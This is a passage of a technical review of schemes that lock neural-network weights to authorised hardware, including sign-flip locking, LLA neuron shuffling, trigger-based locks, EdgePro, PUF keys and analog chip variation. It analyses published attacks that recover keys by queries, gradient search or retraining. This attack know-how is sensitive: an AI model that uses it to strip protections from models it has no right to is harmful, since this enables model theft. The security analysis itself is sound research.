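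The S-box adds no secrecy, because anyone can look up the table and reverse it. That leaves w ⊕ k, so the scheme's security depends on how it derives the individual keys from the master key. Alam and colleagues use AES's procedure for deriving round keys. With a 128-bit key, this normally yields 44 words of 32 bits, but their smallest network has 86,166 weights. If the scheme repeats the words, it reuses keystream. If it continues the sequence, any four neighbouring words determine all the others, so an attacker who knows four neighbouring 32-bit weights (zeros, for instance) could unlock the whole model. Ordinary AES encryption would be safer in either case.

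Alam and colleagues also compare their scheme with HPNN when an attacker trains the locked model further on 10% of the original data. They quote accuracies for HPNN of 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, while their own locked models did no better than guessing. This comparison makes their scheme look stronger than it is, because an attacker would do better to replace the encrypted weights with fresh ones before training. HPNN's results suggest that an attacker with only the model file and some data can get a useful model without finding the key.

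### How queries reveal the signs

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with query access can recover HPNN's key exactly. The attacker needs the file and the working model's numerical outputs, but no training data.

The attack exploits the kink in ReLU at 0. The neuron from the example has a sum of 0 for the input (0.8, 1), because −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. The attacker can calculate this point from the file, and the point is the same for either key bit, since reversing the sign of 0 changes nothing. The attacker then raises x₂ to 1.1, which makes the sum 0.03. If K = 0, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.03. If K = 1, the chip turns the sum into −0.03 and the output stays at 0. The attacker therefore compares the working model's answers before and after the step. If they differ, K = 0. A small step in the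 opposite direction confirms K = 1.

In a real network, changing the input usually affects many neurons at once, but the attacker has to isolate one. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so near a given input, changing the input by v changes a layer's sums by Av, where A is a matrix that the attacker can compute from the weights and the key bits of earlier layers. To test neuron j alone, the attacker solves a system of linear equations to look for a direction v for which Av is 1 at position j and 0 everywhere else. The attack starts with the layer nearest the input and works forward, since each layer's matrix depends on the signs in the layers before it.

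Such a direction may not exist if the layer has more neurons than an earlier one. In that case, Li and colleagues replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1. They keep the weights fixed and train these numbers until the outputs match those of the working model. Because this can leave errors, they check the result against the next layer. The positions of that layer's kinks depend on all the signs so far, so the attacker can predict where a kink should be and query the working model around it. If there is no kink there, the attacker flips the least certain signs and tries again.

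The attack recovered every key bit in all 12 locked networks. The table shows some of these networks. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and the vision transformer is a version that uses ReLU.

| Network and task | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 | 0.2 seconds |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.4 seconds |
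| LeNet, MNIST | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 17,296 | 4 minutes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

Li and colleagues conclude that HPNN-style locking is insecure, as is every variant they can foresee, including those that multiply a sum by a secret number or change single weights. Pasquini (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, had already extracted secret key bits from another key-based network with relatively little effort.

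The evidence for this conclusion is strong for small networks but less complete for large ones, because the locks in the large-network experiments barely reduced accuracy. A ResNet18 with 196 protected neurons lost only 0.3 points of accuracy with a wrong key, so nobody would need to attack the lock. A developer would have to protect many more neurons to make the network unusable without the key, and the attack becomes much harder as keys grow. On ResNet18, using about three times as many key bits meant the attack needed seven times as many queries. In the worst case, the number of corrections doubles with every uncertain bit.

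The argument about kinks also doesn't apply to the many language models that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, but training the signs as adjustable numbers works with smooth functions too. The same group later tried this training on language models whose most influential neurons carried sign flips. For one model with 4 billion weights, it recovered 100% of the key bits in several settings.

### Shuffling the outliers of a language model

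That later work, *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is the group's own replacement for HPNN and is designed for large generative models. LLA, short for logic-locked accelerators, locks a finished model by shuffling the outputs of selected neurons in an order that only the authorised chip can reverse.

Language models are usually transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Part of each block is a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A matrix W_up expands the token's numbers X, a function σ acts on each result, and a second matrix W_down brings the list back to its original length:

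Y = σ(XW_up)W_down.

Large models tolerate much random damage, so flipping a few hundred arbitrary signs has little effect. But they depend heavily on a small number of unusually large values, called outliers. Li and colleagues cite a study of Llama-7B in which suppressing six top outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of normal weights.

To find the neurons that cause the outliers, LLA runs random inputs through the model and identifies which numbers in Y are on average more than five times as large as the mean. It then scores each neuron between the two matrices by multiplying its average output by the total size of its weights leading to those numbers. LLA protects the highest-scoring neurons. These are all in the first block where outliers appear, so earlier blocks don't reveal where the outliers should be.

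If LLA shuffled these neurons directly, an attacker could mute them one at a time to find the few that matter very much, then try out the possible orders of those few. LLA therefore spreads the outliers evenly over all protected neurons before the shuffle.

The derivation relies on orthogonal matrices, for which MMᵀ = I. Multiplying by M and then by its transpose Mᵀ changes nothing, so a developer can insert such a pair anywhere. LLA begins with a matrix P that moves the protected neurons to the front:

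Y = σ(XW_up)PPᵀW_down = σ(XW_upP)PᵀW_down.

P can move inside the brackets because σ treats each number separately, so it doesn't matter whether the reordering happens before or after. Next come a matrix R, which mixes the protected neurons, and a matrix K, which shuffles them according to the chip's key:

Y = σ(XW_upP) R K (KᵀRᵀPᵀW_down).

The developer multiplies out W′_up = W_upP and W′_down = KᵀRᵀPᵀW_down in advance. What remains is

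Y = σ(XW′_up) R K W′_down.

The file contains W′_up, R and W′_down, and the chip supplies K. R must stay a separate step because it comes between σ and the secret shuffle.

For n protected neurons, R uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1, scaled by 1/√n and combined with random sign changes. Suppose four protected neurons output (8, 0, 0, 0), with one outlier. R might turn this into (4, −4, 4, 4), where all the numbers have the same magnitude. In this example, the key swaps the first two positions. On the authorised chip, K swaps them, W′_down swaps them back and reverses the mixing, and the rest of the computation uses (8, 0, 0, 0). An ordinary chip omits the first swap, but W′_down still performs the second. Reversing the mixing then gives (0, 0, −8, 0), so the outlier is on a different neuron and has the opposite sign.

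### The switches in the accelerator

Many accelerators multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass data to their neighbours. The results leave the grid on parallel lanes. LLA adds a Beneš network to each group of lanes. This network is made of switches with two inputs and two outputs, and one key bit per switch determines whether the signals go straight through or cross over.

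A Beneš network needs 2log₂m − 1 stages of m/2 switches to put m lanes into any order, where m is a power of 2. For 16 lanes, that is 7 × 8 = 56 switches. Each switch takes one key bit, which makes 3.5 bits per neuron. A model with 2,048 protected neurons has 128 groups of 16, so its key has 128 × 56 = 7,168 bits.

An attacker has less to guess than the key's length suggests, because on average about 3,400 settings of a group's 56 switches produce the same lane order. Sixteen lanes have 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders, or about 44 bits per group. All 128 groups together have about 5,700 bits, far too many to search. The main danger would be a way to test one group at a time, because a determined attacker who can check guesses quickly could search 44 bits. R is meant to prevent this by making the outputs depend on all the groups at once.

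A control circuit activates the shuffle only for the multiplication by K and otherwise leaves the lanes in order. It also delays the faster lanes so that all signals reach the switches in the same clock cycle. Li and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 0.1% for 7,168 key bits. That is plausible, since multiplying by R takes about 2,048² ≈ 4.2 million multiplications per token, and a model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 8 billion. However, the figure is a count of operations rather than a measurement on a chip with these switches, since the experiments ran on an ordinary GPU.

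If an attacker can read the accelerator's memory, as on the Jetson, this design protects the weights better than decryption does, because the weights in that memory are still locked. But the values entering and leaving the switches must not both reach that memory, since an attacker could compare them to work out the order.

For the same reason, an attacker with the chip must not be able to run arbitrary programs on it. Anyone who could send the numbers 1 to 16 through the switches with the shuffle active could learn the shuffle from the order in which they came out. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody can run an unauthorised model on the hardware. This assumption is demanding because the chip would have to reject every program its owner had not approved.

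Each version of W′_down also works with only one key, but giving each chip its own key would be practical. The key affects only the order of the 2,048 protected rows of W′_down, which take up about 17 megabytes in a model with 4,096 16-bit numbers per row. The developer could send every customer the same large file, plus a small individual file containing these rows.

### How well does the shuffle hold up?

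Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models from the Minitron family, two with 4 billion and two with 8 billion weights, and protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons. Without an attack, LLA made the models unusable in every configuration, while HPNN caused only slight damage in most. When the researchers locked random neurons or a random block instead, the models worked almost as before. When they left out R, some keys happened to keep most of the important neurons in place and so did little harm.

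The strongest attack tested replaces the secret order with a matrix of adjustable numbers and trains it until the outputs match those of the working model. Within two hours on one RTX A6000 GPU, the best of three attempts put at most 86% of the neurons back in their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were.

The comparison between the two key sizes shows that protecting more neurons makes this attack considerably harder. The absolute numbers are less reassuring, because a thief who wants a valuable model can run the attack for more than two hours and on more than one GPU. The researchers expect larger models to be harder to attack because they have more outliers, but did not test any. They also acknowledge that LLA works less well on very small models without prominent outliers.

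A file-only attacker may find clues to the correct order in the weights. R is in the file, so the attacker can guess an order for W′_down, reverse the mixing and check whether the result looks like a trained matrix, with a few large weights in the usual places. A wrong order would tend to spread those large values across many weights. If the developer adapted the model from a public one, the attacker could also compare the rows with the public version. Li and colleagues hope that the random signs in R hide such patterns, but their attacks compare outputs rather than search the weights.

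Ignoring the key may be even easier. The attacker already has W′_up and R, and can treat KW′_down as a single unknown matrix. In the example with 2,048 protected neurons, the shuffled rows contain 8.4 million weights, about 0.1% of an 8-billion-weight model. The attacker can replace them with new weights and train only those to imitate the working model. Li and colleagues list this kind of distillation as a limitation, since an attacker with enough computing power could replace the entire protected block. They don't measure how much would be enough, which is probably the most important number for judging the lock. Placing all the protection in one block helps against attacks on the key but makes the block easier to replace.

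### Triggers and secret neuron values

The key can also be part of the input, as with the trigger pattern in *Authority Backdoor*. The owner trains a classifier on images with the trigger, which are labeled correctly, and images without it, which are given random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 94.13% accuracy with the trigger and 6.02% without it. An unprotected network reached 94.23%.

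The experiments used a fixed 3×3-pixel patch instead of a trigger derived from a device's hardware, so they tested the lock but not its connection to a chip.

An attacker who knows about the scheme can search for a trigger by gradient descent. The attack adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, to make the network classify

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

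correctly for as many labelled images x as possible. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the trigger small. The table compares the basic scheme with a hardened version. GTSRB is a set of traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet contains photographs in 200 categories.

| Network and task | Basic: owner's trigger | Basic: attacker's trigger | Hardened: owner's trigger | Hardened: attacker's trigger | Hardened: no trigger |
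|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.18% | 14.34% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 98.55% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.24% | 14.64% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.03% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.86% | 12.18% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.20% | 86.15% | 60.88% | 28.10% | 31.95% |

In the basic scheme, the attacker's trigger works about as well as the owner's, except on Tiny ImageNet. The attacker doesn't have to reproduce the chip's secret, because any pattern with the same effect will do, and such a pattern works on any machine. An attacker with only the model file and some labelled images can therefore break the binding without access to the chip.

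The hardened version uses randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the same answer, the vote stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

R = sΦ⁻¹(p),

where s is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. (This R is a distance, unrelated to LLA's matrix.) With s = 0.9 and p = 0.9, R is about 1.15. The attack then gained almost nothing, but authorised users paid heavily for it. They lost about 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two-thirds of the original accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and they have to run the network many times for each vote.

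The mathematical guarantee is also limited, because it only ensures that changes smaller than R cannot alter the vote. The owner's trigger has to alter the vote, so it must be larger than R, and an attacker can search for larger triggers too. The experiment shows only that one search, which favored small triggers, failed.

*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) puts the secret inside the network. Its method, EdgePro, picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random, holds their outputs at secret values, and multiplies each layer's outputs by a secret factor. As in *Authority Backdoor*, the network learns correct labels with the secret values in place and wrong labels without them. A protected ResNet-18 scored 87.10% on CIFAR-10 with the secrets and 11.71% without them, while an unprotected one scored 87.28%. The protected networks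 took 36.5% longer to run on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested how long it takes to find the secret values by trial and error in a small digit classifier. With one secret neuron, the search took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes. In one case it settled on the wrong neuron and the wrong value but still restored 97.9% accuracy. With two secret neurons, it took 13 hours if the attacker knew which layers to search and otherwise ran out of time. These times probably reflect the slowness of trial and error more than the strength of the lock, because gradient descent, which found the triggers in *Authority Backdoor*, can adjust all the candidate neurons at once.

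EdgePro also has a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the device's memory at all times, but the device needs the secret values for every inference. Unless a protected part of the chip inserts them, the attacker can read them from memory.

### A PUF key that swaps neurons

A 2025 design by Rajendran and colleagues ties the key to the network's batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum by a factor γ and adds a constant β. In a network whose neurons output only +1 or −1, γ and β effectively set the threshold at which a neuron switches. The chip's PUF supplies a 256-bit key, with one bit for each pair of neighbouring neurons in a layer of 512. If the bit is 1, the developer swaps the two neurons' weights along with their γ and β. The next layer's weights still match the original order, so the network computes incorrectly until the authorised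 chip regenerates the key and swaps the neurons back.

This digit classifier still partly works without its key, so an attacker can search for the key bit by bit. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, the attacker does this using the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled images, without querying the working model.

The attack recovered an average of 85% of the key bits in about seven minutes and raised accuracy to 93.5%. Testing all combinations of eight bits at a time took nearly an hour and raised these figures only slightly, to 87% of the bits and 93.9% accuracy. The experiments used random numbers as keys instead of a PUF's output, but a real PUF would have made no difference because the attack doesn't interact with it.

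The attacker didn't need the remaining 15% of the key, so LLA's figure of 86% for 256 protected neurons looks worrying. The two cases are not directly comparable, because LLA mixes the neurons before shuffling them so that each error does more damage. Still, the share of recovered positions is hard to interpret without knowing how well the partly restored model works.

### What if the attacker learns the trigger or retrains?

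A trigger that leaks from an authorised device works on any machine, and it is harder to replace than an encryption key. With encrypted weights, the developer could at least issue the next version under a new key within minutes. Changing the trigger requires retraining the network, and the stolen version still works with the old trigger.

The developer could have the chip compute a different trigger for each input, so that recorded triggers would be useless for new inputs. But the network would then have to recognise correct responses that were not in its training data, so its weights would need to contain a fairly accurate model of the PUF, which an attacker could study in the file. A separate program could check the response instead, but an attacker could run the network without that check.

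There is little evidence that a locked model can withstand retraining. *Authority Backdoor* reports that ten passes over 100 ordinary images failed to restore a locked model, whose accuracy without the trigger stayed below 1%. An attacker might easily have thousands of images. The paper's plots of the network's internal values also show faint groupings by category, so the locked network still contains useful features, and an attacker may need to replace only its final layers.

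Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the test images for further training. EdgePro withstood this training better than three competing methods, especially on harder tasks, where its accuracy without the secret values stayed at about a quarter of theirs. Removing the least important 60% of the neurons worked better on the digit classifier, raising its accuracy from 11% to as much as 62%, but had little effect on the larger networks.

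*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* also compares its key search with training a new network on the same 5,000 images. The new network reached 59% accuracy, which seems very low for handwritten digits. Pan and colleagues retrained a network from fully encrypted weights with 6,000 images and reached 96%, so a better-trained new network might well have matched the 93% that the attack recovered.

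## Why do weights fitted to one analog chip fail on another?

Weights fitted to one analog chip contain corrections for that chip's manufacturing errors. A second chip has different errors, so the corrections don't match them and usually make its results worse. This kind of binding needs no key and no extra circuit, but its strength depends on how large the errors are and how long they last.

### How a crossbar multiplies

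An analog chip represents numbers as voltages and currents instead of bits. In a crossbar, a memory cell sits at every crossing of horizontal and vertical wires and stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the network's inputs as voltages to the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage (I = GV), so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from the cells along each vertical wire add up in that wire.

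Suppose two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and their cells in one column have conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens. The cells pass currents of 5 and 4 microamperes, so the column delivers 9 microamperes, which is the weighted sum a neuron needs. Conductance can't be negative, so a weight usually takes up two cells in neighbouring columns, and the chip subtracts the second column's current from the first's. If the cells in the second column have conductances of 30 and 40 microsiemens, that column delivers 3 + 8 = 11 microamperes, and the difference is −2 microamperes. The two weights are therefore 50 − 30 = 20 and 20 − 40 = −20 microsiemens.

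A crossbar with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns carries out a million multiplications at once, and the weights never leave the memory. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that analog chips can save much of the energy that digital chips spend on switching and on moving data. But small errors affect the result. A cell with a conductance of 52 microsiemens instead of 50 contributes 4% too much current, and unlike in a digital circuit, no later stage restores the intended value.

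### Which errors belong to the chip?

Device variation is the only crossbar error that both differs between chips and lasts long enough to tie weights to one chip.

| Source of error | When it changes | Can it tie weights to one chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Device variation | hardly at all, apart from ageing | yes |
| Programming error | whenever the chip rewrites the cell | only until the next rewrite |
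| Read noise | at every reading | no |
| Drift | gradually | no, and it spoils the fit |
| Effects of the circuit's layout | hardly at all | no, because all chips of the design share them |

Device variation includes cells that don't work. Borders, Madhavan and colleagues made 36 dies (separate chips on one wafer), each with 20,000 magnetic memory cells, for *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays* (2023). On the median die, 99.2% of the cells worked. The other 160 or so were mostly scattered at random, so each die has its own pattern of defects.

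Programming error arises because the physical process of writing a cell never sets it to exactly the intended value. This error can be the larger problem. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) found that rewriting the stored values was the main reason results changed from one trial to the next on the brain-inspired chips it measured. Reloading a file of fitted weights therefore produces a slightly different network each time, even on the authorised chip.

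Read noise is less harmful than it sounds. Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, calculated how noise spreads through a network of about 400 neurons. Most of the noise averaged out when it was independent in each neuron, but not when a shared cause, such as the supply voltage, disturbed many neurons together.

A small change in temperature can make the weights less accurate even on the authorised chip. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by the same team on a chip that sets its weights by heating tiny rings that carry light. A change of 0.2 °C lowered the chip's accuracy on handwritten digits from a theoretical 99% to 67%.

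Layout effects, like device variation, distort every calculation in a lasting way, so the two are easy to confuse. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, measured a 16×16 array of memory cells. When they activated two input lines together, the result was smaller than the sum of the two separate results, and the gap was largest for adjacent lines. A simulation of the layout without device variation showed the same trend, with less spread. Weights that correct for a layout effect should work on every chip of the same design, so at most they bind the network to that design.

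### Mortal computation

Hinton introduced "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). In a passage quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he describes hardware whose connections and responses vary in unknown ways from one copy to the next. A network that learns on one copy uses that copy's peculiarities, so its weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" and the computation "dies with the hardware". He calls the weights of digital networks immortal because they work on any other copy of the hardware.

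Hinton thought this loss worth accepting because it could save a great deal of energy and make the hardware much cheaper. Making analog circuits alike is expensive because it requires larger transistors. The mismatch between two transistors is typically inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so halving it takes four times the area. In *Precise deep neural network computation on imprecise low-power analog hardware*, Binas, Neil and colleagues (2016) similarly argue for letting training compensate for mismatch. From simulations, they estimated that their small, imprecise circuits would be at least three times as efficient as the digital chips of the time.

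Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. Someone who measured the hardware well enough could reproduce the computation elsewhere, which matters if variation between chips is meant to lock weights to one of them. On the stronger reading, the hardware does something that no ordinary program can. The modest reading is enough for the crossbars and circuits in this section, since researchers simulate them on ordinary computers.

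### Why corrected weights can be worse than uncorrected ones

Suppose the largest weight in a network is 1 and a typical weight is 0.25, positive or negative. Each cell on chip A adds its own fixed error, typically 0.05. For n inputs of typical size x, the weighted sum has a typical size of 0.25x√n, because the positive and negative terms partly cancel. The errors add up in the same way to 0.05x√n. The ratio is

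0.05 / 0.25 = 20%,

so the outputs are typically off by a fifth. More inputs don't help, because the output and its error grow at the same rate.

Let W now stand for the ideal weights, and D_A and D_B for the fixed errors of the two chips as before. If training on chip A cancels the errors exactly, it produces the weights W − D_A. On chip B, these act as

(W − D_A) + D_B = W + (D_B − D_A).

They now include B's errors as well as A's errors with the sign reversed. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the outputs are off by

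√(0.05² + 0.05²) / 0.25 ≈ 28%.

The ideal weights W without any correction would be off by only 20% on chip B.

Suppose a single cell should hold a weight of 0.25, and each chip's error is either +0.05 or −0.05. If chip A adds 0.05, the weight corrected for it is 0.20. Programming that weight into chip B gives 0.25 if B also adds 0.05, but 0.15 if B subtracts 0.05, which is off by 40%. If both cases are equally likely, the typical (root-mean-square) error is again 28%.

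The example assumes that the two chips' errors are unrelated. If the chips share a fraction ρ of their error variance, for instance because of their layout, weights corrected for chip A have an error of √(2(1 − ρ)) × 20% on chip B. At ρ = 0.5, this is 20%, the same as for uncorrected weights. At ρ = 0.9, it is only about 9%, so chip A's corrections help on chip B.

The result also depends on the errors being the same size for small and large weights. If each cell were instead off by 5% of its own weight, the outputs would be off by 5% before the correction and 7% after the move. Real training rarely cancels every error. It finds some set of weights that works, which may be more or less sensitive than W − D_A.

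Finally, the example covers only one layer and doesn't directly measure accuracy. As a rough guide, independent errors from four layers would double the figures to 40% and 57%. But a classifier only has to give the correct category the largest output, so it may tolerate large errors or fail because of small ones.

### Training with the chip in the loop

A developer can fit weights to a chip without measuring its errors. In chip-in-the-loop training, the physical chip processes each training example, and a computer uses the chip's output to calculate changes to the weights.

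In the cell with the error of +0.05, an input of 1 should give an output of 0.25, so the developer starts with a weight of 0.25. The chip returns 0.30, which is 0.05 too high. If each step corrects half the error, the next weight is 0.225 and the chip returns 0.275. Further steps bring the weight towards 0.20 and the output towards 0.25. The weight now includes the chip's error with its sign reversed, although nobody has looked for that error.

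In a full network, the computer also has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) describes the usual method. In the forward pass, researchers measure how often the chip's neurons fire. In the backward pass, an ordinary computer uses these measurements to calculate the weight changes in a software version of the network, then transfers them to the chip. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) used such a loop on an earlier version of the system to repair a small digit classifier that the move from software to hardware had distorted. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes the same approach for crossbars, because the learned weights then compensate for an array's fixed errors.

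The software version must match the chip closely enough that training changes the weights in the right direction, but the match doesn't have to be exact. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, training with a model that ignored the device's large errors reached only 67.7% accuracy. Adding six small networks that learned to predict the errors raised accuracy to 92.3%, but training took more than three times as long.

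An alternative is to measure the chip first, then train entirely on a computer. Borders and colleagues needed about two minutes to test all the cells on a die. Binas and colleagues described each neuron of their chip by a single number, the ratio of its output to its input, and trained a network with those ratios built in. Both methods require separate training for each chip. Afroz, Sayem and colleagues call chip-in-the-loop training expensive but consider it necessary for high accuracy on analog chips.

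Some chips can do even more of the training themselves. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) designed a circuit in which every connection has the same strength in both directions. The circuit first runs normally and settles at the currents x. It then runs again with the output error as its input, which yields the currents d. The required change to the connection between cells i and j is proportional to d_i x_j + d_j x_i. In simulation, the gradient computed this way agreed with the true gradient to within 1.9%. Because both runs use the same imperfect circuit, the computed gradient accounts for most of its flaws.

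On-chip training can use ordinary memory. *A variation tolerant in memory machine learning classifier via on chip training* uses a standard SRAM array for analog arithmetic, and training adapts to the individual chip's variation. In *Advancing Memristive Analog Neuromorphic Networks* (2016), however, on-chip training was difficult because the memristors (resistors that keep their setting) in the crossbars differed widely in the voltage needed to change them. Importing weights from a computer and then adjusting them on the chip worked much better than training on the chip from the start.

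### How much accuracy is lost?

The obvious test is to fit weights to one physical chip, load them onto another and compare the accuracy. Few researchers have published such a test, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. The table shows how seldom the accuracy on the second chip is available. Iris is a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers of three species.

| Source | Hardware | Task | Weights not fitted to the chip | Fitted weights on their own chip | Fitted weights on other chips |
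|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chaffey | simulated circuits, worst 4 of 10 | Iris | 53–63% | 88–96% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | simulated optical mesh | digits | 69.1% | 92.3% | 58.6% |
| Borders and colleagues | 36 real dies, measured and then simulated | reduced digits | varied widely | 94.8% on average | no figure |
| Binas and colleagues | one real chip | Iris | not reported | 100% | not reported |

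Xu and colleagues' result fits the worked example well. The fitted weights lost 34 points when moved to other simulated devices with errors of the same size, and scored about 10 points lower than weights trained without accounting for the errors. Only the network's last layer was optical, so a single analog layer was enough to cause the loss.

The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the sharpness of the solution. Small changes to the fitted weights raise the network's error steeply, with a maximum curvature of 246 compared with 130 for the unfitted weights. Both explanations could be true, and the simulation doesn't separate their effects. The 58.6% accuracy is still far better than guessing among ten digits, so the variation amounts to a soft lock in this simulation.

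In Jin and Chaffey's simulations, a few millivolts of mismatch were enough to make fitting necessary. Their transistors work in a range where current depends exponentially on voltage, so an offset of 5 millivolts changes the current by about 14%. Weights trained in software scored 90% there on a test set of 30 flowers. When copied into circuits with a typical mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, they scored 93.3%, or one more flower correct. Median accuracy was 86.7% at 3 millivolts and 76.7% at 5 millivolts.

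The manufacturing data predict a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts for the fairly large transistors in the design. By the square-root rule, a mismatch of 5 millivolts corresponds to transistors with about a fifteenth of the area. The cheap, compact chips that Hinton had in mind would therefore need fitting much more than carefully made ones. But Jin and Chaffey did not load one retrained circuit's weights into another circuit, so their experiment can't confirm that fitted weights do worse there than unfitted ones.

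Borders and colleagues provide the best data from physical devices, with 36 dies, although they measured the cells and then calculated the network's outputs in software. Ordinary variation between working cells raised the average error only from 4% to 4.3%. Defective cells did much more damage, because a short circuit can act like a weight of 10 to 80 in a network whose other weights are −1, 0 or 1.

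Training for a particular die reduced the average error to 5.2% by adjusting the other weights to make up for that die's defects. On a die with defects elsewhere, these adjustments correct for defects that aren't there. Borders and colleagues observed that weights trained for one die did not perform the same on others, but they didn't report how much worse the results were. The 5.2% average also excludes three badly damaged dies, and the researchers replaced all defective cells in the second layer with working ones because training couldn't make up for them.

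Other results suggest that the loss can be small. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) compared five physical chips that compute with capacitors, each of which classified 4,078 test samples ten times. All five chips matched the software network's answer in every run on 90.3% of the samples. On each chip, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was below 0.14%. These weights were not fitted to any one chip, so this isn't a direct test of binding either. But if a chip's errors are so small that software weights already work on it, training on that chip has little error to correct for, and the resulting weights still work on other chips.

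In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), training with hardware errors made networks more portable. When moved to another chip, apparently in simulation, two of them lost almost no accuracy and a third lost less than 2%. Networks trained in software without these errors lost much more. The kind of error probably explains why this result seems to contradict the worked example. Programming error changes with every update, so training can't cancel it and has to find weights that tolerate it. Some researchers aim for this tolerance deliberately, as in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022).

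In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), researchers transferred the settings of a learning procedure between physical chips, but not the learned weights. They tuned the settings, such as how quickly the procedure changes the weights, separately on three brain-inspired chips, then tried each chip's settings on the other two. In all six cases, the chip learned to play a simple game about as well as with its own settings. An owner whose chip breaks could therefore reuse the training procedure on a replacement, but would still need the training data to retrain the weights.

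## Can one set of weights be made to work on many imperfect chips?

Hardware-aware training produces weights that work on any chip of a given type, because the network practises with the errors that such chips typically have. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Fitting the weights W to chip A means minimising

L(W + D_A),

where D_A stands for chip A's fixed errors. Hardware-aware training instead minimises the average over all the chips that the factory might produce:

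E_D[L(W + D)].

The developer measures a sample of chips to learn how large the errors usually are, but doesn't need to measure the chip that will run the model.

The computer approximates this average with random samples. For each small batch of training examples, it draws new errors and adds them to the weights. It then calculates how the weights should change, applies the change to the clean weights and discards the errors. Because the errors keep changing, training produces weights that tolerate errors rather than cancel one particular set.

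### Why hardware-aware training favours flat solutions

For small errors, the loss on an imperfect chip is approximately

L(W + D) ≈ L(W) + Σ gᵢDᵢ + ½ Σ HᵢⱼDᵢDⱼ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i and H describes its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the errors are independent, average out to zero and have a typical size σ. The slope term then disappears from the average, and so do all the products of two different errors. What remains is

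E_D[L(W + D)] ≈ L(W) + ½σ² Σ Hᵢᵢ.

Hardware-aware training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for curvature. The penalty favours flat solutions, whose loss changes little when the weights change, over sharp ones.

For example, suppose a network with a single weight has two possible solutions. The sharp one has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 200, and the flat one has a loss of 0.15 and a curvature of 20. With σ = 0.05, the average loss is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 for the sharp solution and 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175 for the flat one. The flat solution is worse by 0.05 on perfect hardware, but it becomes better once σ exceeds about 0.024.

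On easy tasks, training for flatness may barely reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits on a small optical chip that sets its weights with heated rings. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware training, a related method that minimises the worst nearby error instead of the average one. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the slope there and uses it to update the original weights. Both methods reached 99.0% accuracy in training, but sharpness-aware training reduced the largest curvature from 747 to 1.2. On the real chip, accuracy was 80% with ordinary training and 97% with sharpness-aware training.

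### What does each remedy need from the chip?

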